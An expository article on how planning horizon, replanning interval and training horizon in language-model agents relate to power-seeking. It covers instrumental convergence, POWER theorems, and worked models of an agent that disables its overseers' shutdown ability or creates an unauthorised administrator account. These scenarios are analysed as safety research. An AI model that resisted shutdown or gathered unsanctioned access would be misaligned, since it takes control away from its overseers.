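# Short replanning horizons in language-model agents and their effect on power-seeking

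## Language-model agents, plans and the four kinds of horizon

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a large language model (a neural network that produces text) chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out. Companies use such agents to write software, search the web and handle office work that takes many steps. Many of these agents plan some way ahead, act, read the result and plan again, much as the controllers of robots and chemical plants do.

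Theorists of AI risk have long associated long-term planning with the danger that an AI system might gather resources, keep its options open or resist being switched off, because doing so helps with whatever goal it has. If they are right, an agent that looks only a short way ahead may have less reason to do these things, but it may also be worse at its job. Both claims depend on what "horizon" means, and writers on agents use the word for several different quantities.

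### From a language model to an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. A program called the scaffold, or harness, turns it into an agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, includes in the scaffold the control loop, the sandbox where tools run, the code that reads and writes memory, and the logic for retrying after a failure.

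Suppose a company gives an agent the two-week job of moving its customer database to a new server. The scaffold places the instruction, the notes so far and the latest observation (say, a list of the tables on the old server) in the model's input. The model writes some reasoning and then a command that copies a table. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model issues a command that ends the job or the scaffold stops it. In the simplest design the model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so on day nine it can use what happened on day two only if the record contains it. This is one reason the scaffold matters so much. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold.

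The best-known version of the loop is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) let a language model with fixed weights produce "thoughts" as well as actions that touch the outside world, such as a Wikipedia search. A thought is a passage of free text that has no effect on the outside world and is only added to the context for the next step. Between one and six worked examples in the prompt were enough to convey the format. On Fever, a fact-checking benchmark, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for reasoning without actions and 58.9% for actions without thoughts. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several Wikipedia passages, it scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning without actions. In a hand-labelled sample, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning without actions and none of ReAct's, while 47% of ReAct's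 failures were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action.

In ReAct, the model thinks before every action on question-answering tasks, but on tasks with many actions Yao and colleagues let it decide when to think. The model can use a thought to choose its next action, and also to break a goal into parts, draw up a plan or revise the plan later. A ReAct agent on the database job could plan all fourteen days on the first morning and amend the schedule after each command. The design is still in use. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran ten recent models in a simple ReAct-style loop to see whether they would break rules for the sake of a task.

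An open-loop planner, by contrast, makes one full plan and never replans. On the database job, the model would write every command on Monday morning and the scaffold would run them in order. Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025), in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, list what can go wrong with this in robotics: the plan may be mistaken, a correct plan may fail in execution, and the surroundings may change. The database job could fail in the same ways. The model might overlook a dependency, a copy might time out, or an employee might add a table on day five.

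Receding-horizon planning, which engineers call model predictive control (MPC), falls somewhere in between. The agent plans a fixed number of steps, carries out the first one or few, and then plans the same number again from its new position. In *LLMPC*, Maher (2025) used a language model this way to push a mass on a spring towards a target. The model proposed five candidate sequences of forces over a three-step horizon, a formula scored each sequence, and the controller executed two steps of the best one before planning again. A migration agent that worked this way might plan ten commands, run two, and then plan ten more.

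But the label alone is not enough to tell how far ahead an agent looks. When Maher applied the same framework to travel itineraries, the model proposed the entire trip in every round and received a list of the constraints it had broken.

### Four horizons

A planning agent has four kinds of time horizon. The table illustrates them with invented numbers for the database job, assuming the job takes 600 commands.

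| Term | Meaning | Database job |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon, or lookahead depth | How many steps ahead a plan reaches, and over how many steps its consequences count when the agent chooses it | 10 commands |
| Replanning interval (in engineering, control horizon) | How many actions the scaffold carries out before the model makes a new plan | 2 commands |
| Training horizon | How far back reinforcement learning credits a later reward to earlier actions | 50 commands |
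| Task length | How long the whole job lasts | 600 commands, two weeks |

Reinforcement learning, which appears in the third row, is training that makes actions more likely when reward follows them.

Task length is the easiest of the four horizons to vary separately. If the company has four times as many tables, the job grows to eight weeks, but the agent, its plans and its training stay the same. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the number of steps a task requires as a property of the task, regardless of which system attempts it.

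The replanning interval is a setting in the scaffold. The company's engineers could have the model replan after every command or after every tenth, with each plan covering ten commands either way. The interval can be any length up to that of the plan. Most of the robot systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed replan either after every action or only when something fails, and their designers rarely explain the choice.

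The planning horizon can likewise increase from 10 commands to 600 while the agent continues to replan after every two commands. Long plans with frequent replanning are the usual combination. Language models typically write a plan for the whole task each time they are asked for one, which is why Wang and colleagues left the planning horizon out of their robot experiments.

Wang and colleagues measure the planning horizon by the number of actions in the written plan, but an agent's incentives depend on which consequences enter into its choice. The two measures agree for Maher's spring, since the scoring formula covers only the steps in the plan. They differ when a language model writes down ten commands after reasoning about which ten would make the second week easiest. It would be a mistake to give such an agent a planning horizon of ten, because it considered consequences beyond those ten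 steps.

The training horizon applies earlier, before the company ever sees the agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with both immediate and later rewards. Myopic training, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) develop into a safety method in *MONA*, credits it only with immediate or nearly immediate rewards. They point out that a model trained this way can still behave coherently over long stretches, just as models that learn to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time can write whole paragraphs. The same agent can therefore have a training horizon of one step and a planning horizon of 600. A developer could also do the reverse, rewarding complete practice migrations and then deploying the model in a scaffold that scores only the next ten commands.

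The training horizon is not always obvious. *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes the "incentivized episode", the period over which training actually pushes a model to optimise, from whatever unit the developers call an episode. Finding the incentivized episode means examining how the training updates depend on later consequences. Even then, a model may come out of training with goals that extend beyond that period.

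*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation organisation METR, uses "time horizon" in another sense that can be confusing. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that it completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. This measures capability, so an agent could score highly while planning one command at a time, if it did that well enough.

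### Power-seeking and the instrumental convergence thesis

Behaviour is instrumental when an agent does something because it helps the agent reach a further goal. For example, the migration agent asks for more disk space only because it needs the space for the copy. Most instrumental behaviour is as harmless as this, and no agent could finish a job without it. Power-seeking is instrumental behaviour that increases an agent's ability to achieve many different goals. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith uses "power" broadly, to include freedom, resources, survival, protection from modification and social influence. Formal measures of power broadly track how well placed an agent is to reach valuable states later.

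Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues apply their label for instrumental behaviour to the type of action, without attributing a cause, because an observer sees only the action and has to infer the reason for it. For example, an agent that disables a shutdown script may have worked out that it needs to keep running, or it may have misread its instructions.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful for almost any end, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means. Avoiding shutdown is the standard example. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, describes a robot whose goal is to play good chess, and which should try to stay on because it can't play once someone has turned it off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) connects avoiding shutdown with power in general, arguing that a system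 has no power if it cannot act. Resource acquisition is the other standard example. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot needs computing resources and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors.

Both cases have a counterpart in the database job. Suppose an administrator plans to switch off the agent's own machine at the end of the first week. Postponing the shutdown would help the agent finish the job. An administrator's password for every server in the company would also help, both with this job and with nearly any other.

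How much follows from this is disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 formulation and separates the claim that certain means would serve a wide range of goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue those means. The second does not follow from the first, because an agent with several goals may turn down a means that serves only some of them. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, for example, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught. The claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger still, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish it.

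Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis and finds at least an element of truth in it. But he doubts that it predicts much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what rational agents would do if their desires were picked at random, and finds that they would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their current desires.

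A short horizon can only remove an incentive to seek power that already exists, so these disagreements affect how much safer it could make an agent. They don't undermine the idea itself, which requires only that power be useful for many goals when an agent has time to use it.

### The hypothesis

Getting power usually requires giving something up now for a benefit later. The hypothesis is that an agent that chooses its actions only by their consequences over the next few steps has less reason to seek power whose benefits come after those steps. Here, having "reason" to do something means only that the action scores better on the criterion the agent uses to choose.

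On day two, the migration agent could use four commands to create a permanent administrator account for itself. The account would let it move each of twenty difficult tables in two commands instead of four, saving forty commands over the whole job. But the agent will not reach those tables until the second week. An agent with a planning horizon of ten commands therefore counts the four commands needed to create the account and none of the savings, so it does not create the account.

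Suppose the difficult tables come next. The agent can move two and a half of them in ten commands without the account. If it creates the account first, it has six commands left and moves three, so the agent with the short horizon now creates the account too. This is why the hypothesis is that a short horizon gives an agent "less reason" to seek power, rather than "no reason". It also means that no particular number of steps is safe in itself.

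Carlsmith lists an "adequate time horizon" among the conditions for dangerous power-seeking, meaning that the AI must care about consequences far enough ahead to both obtain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into extra computers, but it may not have the time. How long is long enough depends on how fast the agent can work. Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want from AI are short enough that large-scale resource acquisition would probably not be worthwhile, though this reasoning doesn't apply to a task like helping a company grow over five years.

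An exact version of the hypothesis appears in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which defines an agent that plans N steps ahead in its internal model while acting in the world indefinitely. Such an agent never starts an investment in new capabilities that pays off only after more than N steps. Its overseers have less to foresee when they interpret its actions, and a mistake in its reward function about the far future has no immediate consequences for safety. These properties follow from the definition for an agent that only optimises a stated objective over N steps. A language model also has habits learned in training, and the N-step limit may not apply to them.

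*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) says that long-term planning agents generally have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, and proposes that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable ones. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports theorems according to which patience can strengthen an agent's incentive to manipulate its own shutdown button. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) says that a myopic agent seems more likely to give up a form of power once it is done with it, but that there will plausibly be demand for agents that are not myopic, because people have long-term projects such as running factories. These theoretical arguments concern how far ahead an agent's aims and plans extend, not how often it plans.

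That difference is easy to lose, because "short replanning horizon" can mean either replanning often or looking only a short way ahead. An agent that replans after every command, asking each time what will get the database moved by day fourteen, has a strong reason to create the administrator account and up to 600 chances to think of doing so. An agent that plans ten commands, scores them on those ten alone and runs them all before replanning does so a tenth as often, but it has no such reason while the difficult tables are still a week away. The hypothesis is about how far ahead the agent looks, so an experiment that changes only the replanning interval does not test it.

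## Why a longer horizon makes power more valuable

An agent must look further ahead for power to be worth acquiring if the power takes longer to acquire or helps less afterwards. Suppose an agent can either work directly for 1 unit of reward per step, or spend five steps earning nothing while it acquires resources such as faster computers, then earn 2 units per step. Over the next H steps, working directly yields H units and investing yields 2(H − 5), so an agent that counts only those steps does better by investing only if H is greater than 10.

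| Steps counted (H) | Reward from working | Reward from investing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 50 | 50 | 90 |

Investing wins once H exceeds 10. If acquisition takes k steps and multiplies later reward by m, investing wins when m(H − k) is greater than H, which rearranges to

H > km/(m − 1).

A larger multiplier lowers this threshold, but never below k. With five steps of acquisition, the threshold is 55 steps for a multiplier of 1.1, 10 steps for a multiplier of 2, and about 5.6 steps for a multiplier of 10. An agent that counts five steps or fewer never invests, however large the payoff, because the payoff starts after the last step it counts. (This assumes that the agent adds no terminal value, an estimate of how good its position will be after step H.)

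In the database job, creating the administrator account takes four commands and doubles the agent's speed on the difficult tables. If those tables come next, the account is worth creating when the horizon exceeds eight commands. Power often becomes useful only later, which raises this threshold. If the benefit starts d steps from now, and the agent works normally whenever it isn't acquiring the power, acquiring it is worthwhile when H exceeds d + k/(m − 1). With the difficult tables 300 commands away, the horizon must exceed 304 commands.

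Most of the theory uses a discount factor, γ, instead of a cutoff, so a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as a reward now. Working forever for a reward of 1 per step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Investing is worth 2γ⁵/(1 − γ), because the doubled income starts five steps late. The agent therefore invests when 2γ⁵ exceeds 1, which happens when γ is above about 0.871. In general, if investing takes k steps and multiplies income by m, the agent invests when mγ^k exceeds 1.

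A hard limit on the planning horizon removes the incentive to invest for payoffs beyond that limit, however large, while a low discount factor only shrinks it. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would turn down the doubling, but it would invest if the multiplier were above 32. An agent that counts only five steps would not invest at any multiplier.

### Measuring power across many goals

In the investment example, the resources help with one particular reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how useful a position is for many different goals. They use a Markov decision process, a model consisting of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each other state. A reward function R gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. V*(s, γ) is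 the total discounted reward that an agent collects from state s if it follows the best policy for R. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average runs over a probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't change that. The weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ converts a total into a reward per step. POWER is thus the reward per step that an ideal agent could expect from here on, averaged over the goals it might have.

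Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a small graph. From the starting state, the agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each room has an entrance and two inner cells. In the right room, the agent can stay in either inner cell indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay indefinitely in the bottom cell but has to leave the top cell after one step.

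Each state now gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The POWER of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one random number. In an inner cell on the right it is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers, because the agent can settle in the better of two cells. An agent that starts in the bottom cell on the left can be in the better of two cells only on every other step, and it has to return to the bottom cell in between. POWER there is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 7/12 when γ is near 1. The two positions are therefore equally good for an agent that looks one step ahead, but the right-hand one becomes better than the other as the horizon grows.

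The right-hand cell has 1/6 more POWER than shutdown at every discount factor. But POWER is a reward per step, and the discount factor determines how many steps effectively count. In total reward, being in the right-hand cell is worth γ/(6(1 − γ)) more than being shut down, which is about 0.17 at a discount factor of 0.5, 1.5 at 0.9 and 16.5 at 0.99. An agent with a longer horizon would therefore, on average, give up far more reward now to be in the right-hand cell instead of shut down.

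### What the theorems prove at each discount factor

Some of the results hold at every discount factor from 0 to 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers a copy of all the possible futures that another offers, and possibly more, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward functions. Under similar conditions, moving towards the larger set of futures is also optimal for most reward functions. In the small graph, this favours going right over going left.

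"Most" here means that, among all the versions of any reward function made by shuffling its rewards among the states, at least as many strictly favour right as strictly favour left. The proof pairs each version that favours left with one that favours right by swapping the reward of each cell on the left with that of its counterpart on the right. After the swap, the agent can do on the right everything that made left attractive. Versions that favour left therefore can't be in the majority, but they need not be rare.

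The requirement that one set of futures contain an exact copy of another is hard to satisfy, but the results for a discount factor of 1 apply to many more environments. An agent with this discount factor maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the rewards in the states where it ends up matter. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to end up in larger sets of final states, and tend not to end up in any particular final state. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other final states reachable. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own score. The same reasoning applies to a shutdown state.

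Only part of this carries over to discount factors just below 1. Turner and colleagues show that if an action leads to strictly more POWER at a discount factor of 1, it also does so at discount factors close enough to 1. They only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An action that leads to more POWER can also be optimal for fewer goals. In one of their counterexamples, a move that leads to a POWER of 3/4 is optimal for a third of random goals, while a move that leads to a POWER of 2/3 is optimal for the other two thirds.

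At a discount factor of 0, an agent's choice depends only on the reward of its next state. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the left entrance, the right entrance and shutdown are equally likely to have the highest reward. Each of the three moves is therefore optimal for a third of random goals, whatever lies beyond the entrances.

As the discount factor approaches 1, the share of goals for which each option is best moves to about 47% for right, 29% for left and 24% for shutdown, assuming uniformly random rewards. A long horizon therefore makes the ideal agent avoid shutdown more often, but not always. The tendency is much stronger when there are more alternatives. With a thousand other states to settle in, shutdown would be best for only about one goal in a thousand.

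### The same conduct from a different reward

All these comparisons between horizons keep the distribution of rewards the same. If the reward can change along with the horizon, a short-sighted agent can behave exactly like a far-sighted one. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function R and any discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1, there is another reward function R′ that has the same optimal policies at any other discount factor γ′ in that range. The recipe is

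R′(s) = V*(s, γ) − γ′ × (the highest expected V*(next state, γ) that any action gives).

The new reward for a state is its long-term value under the old reward, minus the part of that value that the new agent counts when it looks ahead. The new reward and the part counted by looking ahead add up to the old long-term value, so the new agent ranks its options exactly as the old one did.

In the investment example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 invests and an agent with a discount factor of 0.1 does not. To make the second agent behave like the first, the recipe assigns about 10.4 units to a step of ordinary work, 10.5 to the first step of acquisition, 11.7, 13.0, 14.4 and 16.0 to the other four, and 18 to each step after that. The first step of acquisition now has a slightly higher reward than a step of work, so the agent with a discount factor of 0.1 invests too. It doesn't need to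 look ahead to the eventual gain, because the reward for each step already includes it.

A short horizon therefore limits what an agent does only if the reward stays fixed. But people who want a short-sighted agent to do useful long-term work have a reason to reward it for progress towards distant goals. If they estimate that progress by how much easier the rest of the job has become, they may unintentionally reward the agent for acquiring power.

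### Where power lies in a maze

Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER in grids and mazes to see where it is highest at different discount factors. For each of many reward functions, Harris gave every cell an independent random reward between 0 and 1 and found the best policy, then averaged the results. These results describe ideal agents, so they don't show whether a trained model would find the same policies.

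On a three-by-three grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner. An agent at the centre can move in four directions or stay put, and it can reach every cell within two steps, while an agent in a corner needs four steps to reach the opposite corner.

In a larger maze, the results depend on the discount factor. For a short-sighted agent, POWER is highest at junctions, where it is roughly equal, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. Harris compares two junctions that offer the same number of moves. One is at least ten steps from the bottom right cell, while the other is within seven steps of every cell, but they have about the same POWER for a short-sighted agent. For a far-sighted agent, POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze. Harris varied the discount factor from 0.01 to 0.99 to follow the change, and found the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

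Harris calls the discount factor the "planning horizon", although no agent in these experiments ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps. The concentration of POWER is relative, because each map compares cells at a single discount factor. In absolute terms, POWER rises with the discount factor in these mazes, even at the dead ends. The left-hand room of Turner and colleagues' graph is a counterexample to Harris's claim that it always does.

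The experiments also show that the horizon affects what kind of power is worth having, which the investment example leaves out. A short-sighted agent still values options, but only local ones. By analogy, a database agent that looks two commands ahead might value an open folder it needs, while one that looks 600 commands ahead might value a password that works on every server. People are likely to mind an agent having the password much more.

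Concentration could also bring agents into conflict, since far-sighted agents with unrelated goals would value the same few places. Harris regards the single-agent results as only a hint of this. In a later experiment with two agents, once the agents were far-sighted enough, one came to value being able to trap the other in a dead-end corridor by standing at the entrance. But it valued keeping its own options open even more, and standing there would have reduced them.

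### The value of removing a shutdown risk

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates the value of one form of power, freedom from being switched off. The model is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the calculation works for any agent in the same position. The agent earns a reward of 1 on every step while it runs. After each step, people switch it off for good with probability p. At any time it can "confront" them, meaning disable their ability to switch it off. On that step it earns nothing and takes a penalty of C, but afterwards it earns 1 per step forever.

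If the agent never confronts, each future step counts less because it is further away and because the agent may no longer be running by then. With a discount factor of γ and a shutdown risk of p per step, the value of cooperating is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). The value of confronting at once is γ/(1 − γ) − C, where C is the cost of confronting. If γ is 0.99 and p is 1%, cooperating is worth 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − C, so the agent confronts if C is less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward.

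With the risk fixed at 1%, the gain depends heavily on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Gain from confronting, before costs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.98 |
| 0.9 | −0.17 |
| 0.95 | 2.19 |
| 0.99 | 48.75 |
| 0.999 | 908 |

If confronting carries no penalty beyond the lost step of earnings, the gain is positive when the discount factor is above 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.909 for a 1% risk. The threshold exists only because the agent earns nothing on the step when it confronts. If it kept earning on that step, an agent with any positive discount factor would remove the risk. So confronting is another case of investment, in which acquisition takes one step.

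The same model applies to an agent that counts H steps equally and ignores the rest. A 1% risk of shutdown at each step reduces the agent's expected reward by 0.4 steps' worth when H is 10, 1.8 when H is 20 and 37 when H is 100. While H is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the loss, because the agent counts more steps and is also more likely to have been switched off by the later ones. If the agent gives up only one step of reward by confronting, then confronting is worthwhile when H is at least 15. If it gives up another ten steps' worth, H must be at least 52. A shutdown at a known time gives different numbers, and these matter once the agent replans repeatedly.

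These figures depend on strong assumptions, most importantly that confronting always succeeds. Suppose instead that a failed attempt means immediate shutdown, and that confronting has no other downside. With a 1% risk, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would need about a 51% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. At 0.95 it would need 88%, and at 0.999 only 9%. Uncertainty about success therefore deters short-sighted agents much more than far-sighted ones.

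Saklakov also assumes that the agent earns as much after confronting as before, that nobody can stop it again, and that the shutdown risk is the same on every step whatever the agent does. But people might switch off an agent sooner if they suspected it of planning to resist. Saklakov considers this in a separate game between the agent and its overseers. In that game, if the agent loses nothing by confronting, there is no stable peaceful outcome, because overseers who understand the agent's incentives will try to act first.

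The reward function matters as much as the horizon. Saklakov models an aligned agent, one that shares people's aims, by giving it an enormous penalty C for seizing control, so it never does so at any discount factor. For agents without such a penalty, Saklakov cites Turner and colleagues as showing that "almost all" reward functions lead to avoiding shutdown. This overstates their result, which guarantees only that at least half of the shuffled versions of a reward function do not favour the option with fewer possible futures.

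### Do the theorems show that AI agents will be dangerous?

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) gives detailed objections to such theorems. One is that keeping options open falls far short of taking over. An agent has POWER if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, which doesn't require taking anything from anyone. The theorems are consistent with an agent shutting itself down if that best serves its goal.

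Turner and colleagues agree with part of this. They say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they don't yet understand formally when an agent that seeks POWER will disempower others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who all have power at once, because they are so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. But he thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way.

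Thorstad also objects to using shuffled reward functions to predict what designers will produce. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these actions would favour harming her, but we can't infer from this what a reasonably decent person will do. Similarly, designers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that this claim needs a separate argument, and he seems to be right about that. The theorems give every shuffled version equal weight, so we can't use them to work out which versions designers are likely to choose.

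The theorems also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. A sophisticated agent might realise that these states are all much the same and value them as it values shutdown, but then the number of states is a poor guide to whether it will avoid shutdown. If it would prefer Dreamland, people have an easy way to make it harmless.

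The 24% figure for shutdown in the small graph has this weakness. Splitting the shutdown state into two, with separate random rewards, raises the figure to 38%, although nothing about being switched off has changed. The investment and shutdown-risk calculations don't have this problem, because they start from a particular reward and don't count states, but they depend on the assumption that more resources or a longer life would increase the agent's reward.

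Another objection is that the theorems describe optimal agents, while real systems are trained imperfectly. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the results to many other decision-making procedures, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. Turner also finds that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking. Thorstad regards the claim that these results apply to advanced agents with learned goals as a conjecture, and doubts that simple models of reward-seeking can describe an agent clever enough to overpower humanity.

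Such an agent might also understand why disempowering people is wrong. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad describes asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner answers arguments of this kind by saying that an AI may know what people want and still not do it. A stated refusal is some evidence of what a model values, but how the model behaves when it has tools and a task to finish is stronger evidence.

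### What follows from not knowing an agent's goals

Tarsney's partial defence of instrumental convergence avoids some assumptions in Turner and colleagues' theorems. His agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events and care only about the final outcome, so there are no rewards per step and no discount factor. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one option allows everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If that option extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

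Real options are seldom this easy to compare, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that finds nine outcomes excellent and one terrible prefers the first option, because it can rule out the terrible outcome. An agent that wants one outcome and finds the other nine worthless prefers the second, because it has a 25% chance of getting what it wants instead of 11%.

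None of this shows how likely dangerous power-seeking is, and Tarsney doesn't claim that it does. But he points out that a weak tendency could still matter a great deal, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be alarming. He also thinks the tendency remains if agents can like or dislike power for its own sake, because if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Thorstad would presumably reply that we do know something about those preferences, because people choose how to train these agents.

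Options are much easier to compare when one of them offers near-absolute power, because that much power helps with almost any goal. A short horizon could also make the most difference in this case, if the agent needs many steps to acquire such power.

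## What an agent does when it plans a few steps, acts and plans again

The thresholds for acquiring resources and for removing a shutdown risk each apply to a single decision. An agent that replans faces that decision again every few steps, and each new plan extends a little further into the future. An incentive missing from its first plan can therefore appear in a later one.

### The receding-horizon loop

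Engineers use this way of planning to control machines whose surroundings change while they work. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, sets out the cycle for students. With a planning horizon of H steps and a replanning interval of m actions, it runs as follows:

1. Measure or estimate the current state.
2. Search for sequences of H actions, using a model that predicts the state after each action.
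3. Score each sequence over those H steps, and keep the best one that respects the constraints.
4. Carry out its first m actions.
5. Return to step 1 and look H steps ahead again.

The score in step 3 is

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H + Φ(s_H),

where r₁ to r_H are the predicted rewards for each step, s_H is the predicted final state and Φ is the terminal value. If Φ is zero, nothing after step H affects the choice.

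Standard practice is to set m to 1, and Lee stresses that the rest of the plan is a prediction rather than a commitment. Lee uses "control horizon" to mean the number of actions the optimiser can choose separately before it must hold the last one constant, not the replanning interval.

Lee advises making the horizon long enough to capture the important consequences of the first action. One example is a cart that moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.25 metres to stop. Suppose its controller replans every tenth of a second, looks two steps ahead and has no other reason to slow down. It doesn't predict crossing a safety line until the line is less than 0.2 metres away, which is too late to stop. Looking a full second ahead would leave ample room. A longer horizon lets later consequences affect the choice of action, which is why engineers lengthen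 it and why the safety hypothesis would shorten it.

### A language model in the loop

A language model can do the searching, predicting and scoring. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, an early version for web agents. The agent predicts the result of an action before taking it, because many actions on a real website, such as submitting an order, are hard to undo.

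At each step, the language model proposes several actions and drops those that look irrelevant. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change, imagines a next action on the changed page, and continues for H steps. The model rates each imagined sequence several times as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the scaffold averages the ratings. The scaffold carries out the first action of the best sequence and starts again from the page that actually appears. In one example with H = 2, the agent could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. It clicked "Electronics", which had the highest score, 0.8.

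*Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) borrows more directly from control engineering. Its agent proposes a handful of actions and predicts the next observation for each. It then scores each action from 0 to 100, with lower scores for actions that would advance the task further and look less risky. Each action gets a weight proportional to exp(−score/10), so scores of 20, 30 and 60 would give weights of 72%, 27% and 1%. A language model reads the weights and picks one of the actions or writes a new one, so the agent doesn't always take the action with the best score. With Gemma-4-26B, the agent completed 65.7% of 134 simulated household tasks on the first attempt, against 20.1% for ReAct. Some of that gain may come from the notes the agent keeps on past successes and failures.

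These lookaheads are short. Earlier systems of this kind predict one step ahead and only rarely two, according to *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues tested lookaheads of up to three steps.

But the planning horizon can be longer than the number of predicted steps. WebDreamer rates progress towards finishing the whole task, so its ratings can reflect later consequences even when H is 1. The effect of the horizon is easiest to see in an agent whose score counts only what happens up to step H.

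### The investment example over 100 steps

In the earlier investment example, five steps without income double the agent's earnings from 1 unit per step to 2. Suppose the task lasts 100 steps, the agent replans after every step, and it adds no terminal value.

An agent with H = 8 expects 8 units from working and 6 from investing, so it works. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it never invests and finishes with 100 units.

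An agent with H = 12 compares 12 units from working with 14 from investing, so it starts to invest at once. When it replans after the first step, only four steps of acquisition remain, so continuing is worth 2 × (12 − 4) = 16 units, compared with 12 for going back to work. The advantage of continuing grows with each step, so the agent completes the acquisition. It then works for 95 steps at the doubled rate and finishes with 190 units.

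Neither result depends on the replanning interval. If each agent carried out its whole plan before making another, the totals would still be 100 and 190.

A horizon above the threshold can be much shorter than the task. An agent with H = 11 invests as promptly as one that looks 100 steps ahead. *How long is long enough? (2024)*, a paper on scheduling energy storage, calls a planning horizon a "forecast horizon" if looking further would not change the decisions that the operator commits to now. In the 100-step task, the shortest forecast horizon is 11 steps, so cutting an agent's lookahead from 100 steps to 11 would not change what it does.

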